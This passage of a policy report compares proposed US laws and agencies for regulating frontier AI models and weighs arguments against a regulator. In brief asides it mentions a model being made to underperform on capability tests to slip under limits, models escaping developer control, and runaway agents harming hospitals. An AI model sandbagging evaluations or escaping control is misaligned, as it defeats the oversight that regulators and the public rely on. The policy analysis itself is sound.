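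A developer could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, and wilfully breaking one would be a crime. Breaking the ordinary duties could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so $1 million would be about 0.5 per cent of its daily revenue and $10 million about 5 per cent. The criminal penalty would probably worry its executives more than either fine.

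The July bill created no new right for victims to sue, but it kept general state laws that already let them do so. It stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, liked the bill partly because it would replace differing state rules with uniform ones. Trahan's revision loses that uniformity because it lets stronger state laws stand, which may make it harder to win back Republicans and the industry.

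The FRONTIER Act would have given officials 180 days to write the main rules and large developers a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill established the regulator itself in a single line among the definitions. That line provided for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but set no term or qualifications. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed this official without a Senate vote.

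### The SAFE AI Act

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. They have not formally introduced it, and Beyer said in November that they were still asking experts for advice. The act is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor.

Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. Most release rules don't cover this internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

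According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also limit development by making companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into new models. It could require a certain level of human oversight too, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other bill has directly addressed the possibility that AI systems will build their successors with little human involvement.

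This power would be the hardest to use well. If CAISI limited computing power, a developer could respond with more efficient training. If it limited test scores, the developer could make its model underperform on the test. A rule that a person must approve each experiment is simpler, but a tired engineer could satisfy it by approving 500 a day with little scrutiny. Embedded evaluators would help because they could see whether the engineer was reading the experiments.

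The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. If the final text makes liability strict, a hospital attacked by a runaway agent could claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of.

The November announcement promised civil penalties but gave no amounts. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Utah has written its own AI laws, and keeping them is as much a conservative position as a safety one for a Republican from the state.

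The timetable is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed the bill. Some delay is unavoidable, because the government would have to hire evaluators, get them security clearances and write the standards. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still examining the state's choices about how to carry it out. But Congress could bring in the simplest duties, such as registration and incident reports, within a few weeks.

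### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would set up a full licensing system for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the main benefit would be that a public law would replace unpublished rules and phone calls.

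Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) blamed Congress for leaving social media companies to regulate themselves and warned against repeating the mistake with AI. Schiff particularly liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. Under his bill, independent verification organisations would evaluate models, and the government would base its approval mostly on their tests.

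Relying on outside verifiers could save the Commerce Department from hiring hundreds of engineers, but it could also turn approval into a formality, because an official who can't check a verifier's work will usually accept it. AI tests are harder to repeat than the FCC's equipment tests, so the department would need at least enough staff to rerun a sample of them.

Licensing also gives competitors more to gain from delaying a developer's model. They might press officials to examine it more closely, or complain if it is approved quickly. The law would also need a penalty large enough that no developer would choose to release early and pay it. For a company earning $185 million a day, releasing a month early could be worth far more than the ordinary fines in the July FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues say only the SAFE draft has an ambitious liability system, so MONITOR would probably rely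 more on the approval decision.

### Other plans from Congress and the companies

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). That month, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

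John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, has proposed a new federal office for AI. An office in the executive branch would resemble the Commerce Department plans more than the FCC, because it would normally have one head who answers to the president.

Bernie Sanders wants a pause in AI development until a cabinet-level agency is ready to regulate it. The agency would have more prestige than an office inside the Commerce Department, but its head would sit in the president's cabinet, making it far less independent than a commission. The pause would give developers a strong reason to help Congress create the agency, but it would also give anyone who preferred the pause a reason to delay the agency.

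In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a guide to both legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. Cantwell may soon be negotiating a bill, and principles leave her more room to bargain than a finished bill would.

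In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for, at a minimum, binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE draft meets all three demands, but the revised FRONTIER Act falls short on the first.

AI companies have proposed their own rules. OpenAI's June 2026 framework would require CAISI to test models before release and private assessors to examine developers. It also includes liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for companies that follow the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the framework states liability only as a principle, even though the other duties would have no consequences without it.

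Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic developed from its June framework and that Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

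Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. For example, Lutnick's letter in the Fable 5 dispute gave no details of the danger, but under Anthropic's draft he would have had to show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had promoted them openly since June.

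The size of disaster that would justify blocking a model is the same in both bills. They differ more in what happens before an emergency. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would license verifiers, check their independence and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register. Anthropic had just lost its best model for more than two weeks, so it had an obvious interest in a high bar for shutdowns, but so does anyone who worries about presidents punishing companies they dislike.

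### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so Trahan and Schiff will have to introduce theirs again. They will lose little progress, because none of the three bills was close to a final vote. The sponsors could also merge the bills when they reintroduce them.

The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle most bills that put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule. A federal law that overrides state AI rules becomes less likely, since the Democrats' leading proposals all leave stronger state laws in place.

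The Democratic majority will also be able to investigate without passing a law. Committees can subpoena the unpublished framework for reviewing models or question Lutnick about why he lifted the Fable 5 controls. That could make more information public in a few months than a new disclosure law would in its first year.

But passing a law takes the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will almost certainly have to persuade some Republicans. That makes Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act valuable, though Hashim and colleagues note that one Republican's support does not guarantee that it will pass. Republicans could demand a limit on state laws in return for their votes. Trump might also prefer a Commerce Department regulator to a commission, because a department is easier for him to direct.

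### One dangerous model under four systems

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model on day 0, and its own tests show that the model can break into hospital and power-company networks with little human help. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, has built a filter that stops most dangerous requests, and plans to release the model on day 30. Whichever law applies is already fully in force. The dates of people's decisions are only illustrative.

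This timeline assumes that the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July version's deadlines. The developer compares the test result with the limits in its own framework and reports the risk to the Under Secretary. Its verification organisation can see the full test results. If the organisation decides on day 10 that the risk is imminent, it has until day 13 to tell the Commerce Secretary. On day 14 the secretary issues a provisional order that suspends the model until day 59. To keep the model offline after that, the secretary must make a formal written finding. The final order runs until day 149, and renewing it requires a new finding. Meanwhile, the developer can ask for a quick hearing and then go to the federal district court in Washington.

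If the organisation decides on day 10 that the filter is good enough, the developer doesn't need anyone's approval. It publishes a report on the model and releases the model on day 30. The secretary could still issue an order, but only against the advice of the experts who had examined the model most closely.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators are already on site on day 0, and they test the model before the developer's own engineers can use it. If it fails the government's standard on day 5, the developer can improve the filter and try again, perhaps several times before day 30. The secretary can block the release if the model still seems too dangerous, or order an emergency halt if employees have started using it anyway. If the law were less than 18 months old, though, the evaluators might not be there yet. The secretary would then have only the emergency power and might not know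 it was needed.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer takes the model to a verification organisation and asks the government for approval. Suppose the organisation reports on day 20 that the filter fails one time in 200. Officials must then decide whether that is acceptable, and if they haven't decided by day 30, the developer has to wait. They might approve a limited release to hospitals and power companies, which could use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. The government treated Mythos 5 in much this way in June 2026.

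An FCC-style licence would let the public object before a model is approved. The developer applies on day 3, and the commission announces the application on day 5. For a new radio station, the Communications Act generally makes the FCC wait at least 30 days after the announcement. On the same timetable, the commission could not approve the model before day 35, even if everyone thought it was safe. A hospital association might object, and a rival developer might do so out of self-interest. The five commissioners could then grant the licence, attach conditions, or offer the developer a hearing before refusing, which could take months. A broad public-interest standard would let them consider jobs, competition and prices as well as cyberattacks. The announcement would also have to leave out the details of what the model can do, so that criminals and foreign spies don't learn from it what to steal.

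| System | What happens on day 30 if officials have done nothing? | Can employees use the model before then? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer can release it | Yes, unless an order forbids it |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer can release it only if it meets the government's standard | Not until evaluators have tested it |
| MONITOR Act | It stays off the market | Probably, since approval is a condition of release |
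| FCC-style licence | It stays off the market | Yes, unless Congress also requires a licence for internal use |

Refusing or delaying a release does not remove the danger, because the model already exists. While officials decide, a thief could copy its weights or an employee could misuse it. The July FRONTIER Act covered part of this problem by requiring developers to describe how they protect their weights. An approval system needs similar security rules, because the longer officials take to decide, the longer the developer has to guard a model worth stealing. These rules should apply from the start of training.

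## Would a regulator do more harm than good?

Opponents of an AI commission can accept that frontier models are dangerous and still expect a regulator to make things worse. They predict that the largest developers would shape its rules, that it would act too slowly, that it would fail to control foreign models, and that presidents would use it against companies they dislike. Many would rather rely on the courts, existing agencies or private inspectors.

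### Rules that suit the largest developers

The classic account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler, an economist, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists had assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public when markets fail. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although nearly everyone who writes seriously about capture cites it.

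Regulatory capture happens because some people have much more reason than others to follow what a regulator does. Suppose a lax testing rule saves each of five developers $100 million a year and costs the public $500 million a year in extra risk, or about $1.50 per American. The developers will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, and hardly anyone else will know it exists. Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that they can also get their way through superior expertise, jobs for former officials, and influence over the agenda.

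*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, officials know less about it than developers do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Congress may already depend heavily on the industry's view. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied a Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

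Some opponents think the largest developers want regulation to shut out rivals. Bolt (2026) notes in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported slowing down the most advanced models, and that a slowdown would bind their competitors too. The three companies can afford auditors and lawyers and can withstand long waits for federal approval. Smaller companies might not be able to, so Bolt expects regulation to turn today's leaders into "permanently protected incumbents".

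Stigler's theory has well-known weaknesses. Congress ended the airline board's control of routes and fares after 1978 although most large airlines had objected, which is hard to explain if the industry controlled its regulator. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation* says he overclaimed when he wrote that regulation serves industry "as a rule". According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Stigler's former student Sam Peltzman thinks the article's lasting influence comes more from the question Stigler asked than from his answer. A contributor to ProMarket writes that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a rule will do good. But those beliefs depend partly on the information regulators receive, and an AI regulator would get much of it from developers.

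Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when special interests make a rule worse than it could be but the public still benefits from it, and strong when the rule does more harm than good. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. An AI commission whose tests were too easy would be weakly captured. It could do net harm if those tests replaced stricter state laws, or if it designed expensive tests mainly to keep competitors out of the market.

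There is little evidence so far that developers want rules that keep out competitors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023 but had turned against government approval by 2025. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would make it hard for the government to block any company's model, including a newcomer's. This looks more like an attempt to get lenient rules than to exclude rivals.

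As Thomas argued in defence of a FINRA for AI, the cost of training already keeps most rivals out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. The danger to small companies comes later, because as computing gets cheaper, a threshold that covers only the largest developers today will cover many smaller ones within a few years unless officials keep raising it.

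Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also worries about capture by groups outside the industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose income to AI, and a central regulator would give them a single place to lobby for restrictions. He cites a Nevada bill as an example of what they might want. It would require a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with the profession's work. The problem would be more serious if the commission could restrict any model in the public interest. If it tested only for mass-casualty risks, a lawyers' association would have little to gain from lobbying it.

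### Rules that arrive too late

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office examined 16 significant federal rules and found that agencies had taken about four years on average to complete them. The slowest took nearly 14. At the average pace, an agency that started writing a rule when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have finished in late 2026, years after the chatbot it set out to regulate had become obsolete. Belfield expected the few companies capable of frontier training runs to do only one or two a year, but Ball notes that developers also adjust their existing models almost weekly.

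A new agency would need time before it could begin regulating. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that a licensing system would need months, if not years, to set up its standards and tests. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the order of events matters as much as the speed. If Congress cancels state laws while the federal tests and trained assessors are still years away, the public will have neither state nor federal protection in the meantime. Congress can avoid that by keeping state laws in force until the federal system works.

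Opponents of licensing worry even more about how long each approval would take. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model could speed up work across the whole economy. Its examples include reading medical scans, discovering drugs and finding software flaws. But people can keep using existing models during a review, so they lose only the new model's improvements, and only until the review ends. That loss is modest for a 30-day review but could be enormous for a three-year one.

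Congress can make an agency faster. It could write the main duties into the statute, allow temporary rules, and let the commission issue orders about individual models without first writing a rule for every new technique. It could also set deadlines. In 1992 it let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for quicker decisions, and approvals became much faster. However, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards. The FDA disputed their analysis, but an AI commission could easily face the same temptation to approve a model to meet a deadline.

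### Did the NRC stop reactor building?

Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, wants a regulator much more powerful than today's voluntary testing office. In *AI for the People*, Khanna (2026) calls for "a robust federal agency" that would regulate AI as the government regulates nuclear energy and aviation, and for compulsory outside checks on advanced models. He told the Bucks County Beacon that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is one of the agencies he would base it on. He has not said whether his agency would license each AI model, as the NRC licenses each reactor.

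Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) see it as the best argument against a similar agency for AI. The NRC opened in January 1975, and no reactor completed its whole process, from first application to commercial operation, until Vogtle 3 in Georgia in 2023. Many utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more Americans than nuclear power has. If the NRC caused that outcome, its efforts to protect the public from nuclear accidents made the public less safe overall.

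There is good evidence that reviews by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are slow and expensive. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews of advanced reactors routinely take more than three years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500 million and two million hours of work to get one design certified. NuScale caused some of the delay by redesigning valves in the emergency cooling system during the review, so NRC staff had to repeat much of their work. The NRC also contributed to the delay because it had no clear definition of a "credible" accident, and the two sides spent time arguing over which accidents the design had to withstand.

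But the slowdown in reactor building began before the NRC existed. Utilities started cancelling orders in 1974, when growth in electricity demand fell after the oil crisis. High interest rates then made any ten-year construction project very expensive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues examined five decades of American cost data. They traced more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Some of the soft costs may still be due to the NRC, because inspections and changing requirements can create work for supervisors. Regulation was therefore one cause among several, and the study does not give a single figure for the NRC's share of the slowdown.

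Even companies with NRC approval have found reactors too expensive to build. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors at eight sites. By 2026 their owners had finished two, both at Vogtle. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale's first customers, a group of towns and utilities in the western United States, cancelled their project in 2023 because its costs had risen and too few buyers had signed up.

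The comparison is therefore a weak reason to expect a regulator to stop AI development altogether, but a strong reason to avoid the NRC's way of working. Reactors run for decades, so an owner can recover from a three-year review, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Models also change far more often than reactor designs, and a commission that restarted its review after every change might never finish.

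To speed up the NRC, a May 2025 executive order required it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Projecting from past documents and a small trial, Dave and colleagues estimate that AI agents working for the regulator and the applicant could cut a typical review from 42 months to 15. The agents would exchange questions and evidence in a standard format, while people would still make the important safety decisions. An AI commission could build such a system from the start.

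### Can officials tell whether a model is safe?

Even an honest, fast and well-staffed commission could fail because the task is too hard. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assess four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They find that such rules often miss the harm lawmakers want to prevent, or pursue one goal at the expense of another. For instance, a rule that restricts downloadable models might keep them from criminals but also from the researchers who look for their flaws.

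Guha and colleagues begin with what they consider an earlier false alarm. In 2010 Congress heard warnings that amateur biologists might soon engineer deadly viruses, but no disaster followed. They also compared ChatGPT with Wikipedia and found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers towards making a pathogen. They tested a 2023 chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. But it is still worth asking, as they do, whether controlling the laboratories and raw materials that an attacker needs would be more effective than regulating AI.

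Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, concentrate on licensing. They describe the FDA's system as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and identify conditions that make it work for drugs:

- **The product stays the same.** A molecule does not change after approval, but developers and users can alter a model in ways that make it more dangerous.
- **The regulator knows what to look for.** Doctors understand risks such as liver damage and can estimate them from large trials. Nobody has comparable statistics on AI catastrophes.
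- **The regulator can see the testing.** Hospitals, funders and outside scientists all take part in drug trials. A developer can do most of its testing in private.
- **The regulator can find unapproved products.** Insurers and doctors help to keep illegal drugs out of ordinary medicine. AI has no equivalent, although a very large training run is hard to hide from the company that owns the data centre.

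Even the FDA often struggles to get the evidence it wants. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. Tests also tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but not for a severe enough fall in house prices.

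Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. Federal drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. The government gained the power to review new drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that they worked until 1962. An AI regulator could also start with lighter requirements, such as registration and incident reports, and use what it learned to design better tests.

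Learning this way can also be deadly. Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society may not easily recover from the worst AI disasters, so it would be reckless to wait for one before strengthening the rules.

### What a US regulator can reach

Congress can regulate American developers, foreign companies that sell their models in the United States, and American cloud companies that run them. It cannot make a Chinese laboratory test a model before putting the weights online, where anyone, including an American criminal, can download them. Opponents therefore fear that regulation would slow the more careful developers and leave the danger in place.

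The size of this problem depends on how far ahead American developers are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the gap was still a matter of months late in 2026. A 30-day review would take up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. A 42-month review like those at the NRC would last six times as long as that lead. Both comparisons overstate the loss somewhat, because a developer could usually keep improving a model, and might be able to use it internally, while officials examined it.

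Blocking a dangerous American model might also gain only about seven months before a Chinese laboratory published something similar. That time would be valuable against cyberattacks if software companies and hospitals used it to repair their systems. It would help less against an engineered pathogen, since even the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach the public.

The United States has some influence over foreign developers through the chips they need. Belfield observes that many of the steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. He proposes that governments let developers accumulate these chips only if they accept safety checks, and that exporting countries eventually deny the chips to any country without an approved system of regulation. Ball is more sceptical, because American export controls have led to smuggling and to Chinese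 companies renting chips abroad, and have encouraged China to build its own industry. Within about two years, the controls grew from a narrow list of products into an attempt to regulate data centres around the world. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to train frontier models with less computing power, or on many small clusters.

Strict American rules might also drive laboratories abroad. Carpenter and Ezell take this risk seriously, but drug regulation developed differently. European countries once had looser drug rules than the United States but gradually moved towards the American system, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. Other countries can find it attractive to copy the rules of a large market, though China has stronger reasons to resist American rules on AI than Europe had to resist those on medicines.

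Downloadable models remain the hardest problem. If Congress stopped American companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models, users could switch to Chinese ones. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of publishing the best models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change. Controls on laboratories and suppliers of genetic material would work against biological attacks regardless of which country's model the attacker used, but they would do nothing about cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer.

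### Would an agency make political retaliation easier?

The Cato Institute predicts that an agency with power over AI releases would punish companies the president disliked, and thinks the temptation would be especially strong because AI can produce political speech. The FCC's treatment of broadcasters in 2025 supports that fear. The agency had published procedures, but it still pressured companies that needed its approval. After *Slaughter*, a president could also dismiss AI commissioners who refused to cooperate.

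Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but it considers the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". Its main example is the Fable 5 dispute, in which Anthropic had no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Cato wants Congress to replace this system with one that covers only significant risks and puts legal limits on officials.

A formal agency would make some kinds of retaliation harder. If the law required the commission to base a refusal on a published test, a developer could show a judge that a rival's model had failed the same test and gone on sale anyway. But subtler kinds might become easier. A hostile chair could keep asking questions, delay the company's application, or hint in an interview that its next model might have trouble getting approved.

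Congress could let a developer release its model if the commission had not objected by a fixed date. That would prevent officials from punishing a company by doing nothing, but the commission would need enough staff to meet its deadlines.

A new law also protects developers only if it replaces the informal methods, as the emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act were meant to do. If Congress created a licence but left the export-control letter and the "supply-chain risk" label untouched, the president would have more ways to retaliate.

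### Courts and existing agencies

Liability law needs no new regulator, and it can adapt to harms that nobody predicted. Ball thinks it works well for many uses of AI, and for accidents a developer causes directly, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people. He objects to making developers pay whenever a customer misuses a model. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and intelligence has more uses than a telephone. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells spring water that gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers then do with that intelligence.

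The comparison is limited because a frontier developer has more control over misuse than a phone company does, at least until it publishes the weights. The developer trains its model to reject dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use it, while a phone company does not listen to calls and refuse to connect criminals.

Ball's practical objections are stronger. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller one was more to blame. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money goes to victims, compared with about 85 per cent in a federal programme for people injured by vaccines. In the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left some vaccine makers, doctors and day-care centres unable to afford or even find insurance. A hospital that sued over harm from an AI system might wait years for an unpredictable result.

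Other opponents would rely on agencies that already exist. Susarla's *What Congress can do to keep an eye on AI* responded to Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency by warning that the industry might come to control it. She would strengthen consumer and privacy laws, use bodies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and license auditors instead of developers. Relying on existing agencies suits discrimination by hiring software, because the employment commission already understands hiring, but it suits a general model badly, because the same flaw may affect banks, hospitals and schools at once and no existing agency is responsible for the model itself. Ball gives the example of an AI agent that commits 10,000 frauds in a day. Even if the police investigated each one, the developer could still have little duty to prevent more.

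*Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, published in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, proposes starting with the SEC's disclosure rules, since listed companies currently tell investors little of substance about AI. Better disclosure would help investors more than outsiders, and it would not cover privately held companies.

### Private regulators

Ball's own proposal combines private inspection with protection from lawsuits.

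1. A government commission licenses several private bodies after checking their expertise and their independence from the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of them. The private body sets safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. In return, victims cannot sue the developer when a customer misuses its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
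4. If a private body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses its protection.

Competition is supposed to keep the private bodies efficient and encourage them to try new methods, including using AI to monitor AI. The last step is meant to stop these bodies from competing by being lenient. If one developer's badly inspected model causes a disaster, the other developers certified by the same body suffer too, so developers have a reason to avoid a careless inspector.

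The threat of revoking a body's licence may be too severe to use. If three of the largest developers chose the same body, revocation would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate for the same reason that officials hesitate to close a very large bank. The scheme is also voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out and accept the risk of being sued. If a careful developer joined and a criminal used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital could usually sue only the criminal. Ball suggests that Congress could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, which would reduce this last problem.

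His plan also requires a commission, with members including the heads of expert agencies and people appointed by the president and Congress. The commission would have no broad power to write rules, so lobbyists would have less to fight over, but it would need enough expertise to notice when a private inspector was failing.

Ball drew much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their version is stricter because every company must choose a licensed private regulator. The government can judge those regulators by results, which works best for common harms such as fraud, where a regulator's record soon becomes visible, but badly for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator might go ten years without one and appear to be doing an excellent job.

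Under a proposal from Rep. Liccardo's office, CAISI would identify the industry's best safety practices and raise the standard as those practices improved. A company that met the standard for a particular risk would gain protection from liability under state law. This could keep up with technical progress better than a fixed rule, but the best current practice may still be inadequate. If no developer can reliably prevent jailbreaks, a company could follow the best practice, gain the protection, and sell a model that criminals can misuse.

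These alternatives can also work alongside a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval often coexists with other forms of control, as it does for American drug makers, who face both the FDA and lawsuits.

| Alternative | Handles best | Handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Liability law | Injuries with a clear cause and a company able to pay | Mass deaths, attacks that victims cannot trace to a model, losses larger than the developer's assets |
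| Existing agencies | Harms in one field, such as hiring or lending | Dangerous abilities that no single agency oversees |
| SEC disclosure | Risks that could hurt investors | Dangers to outsiders that do not affect profits |
| CAISI as referee | Known risks with effective precautions | Risks that the whole industry manages poorly |
| Ball's private governance | Misuse that a willing developer can reduce | Developers that refuse to join; victims who lose the right to sue |
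| Compulsory regulatory markets | Frequent, measurable harms such as fraud | Rare catastrophes that reveal a lax regulator too late |
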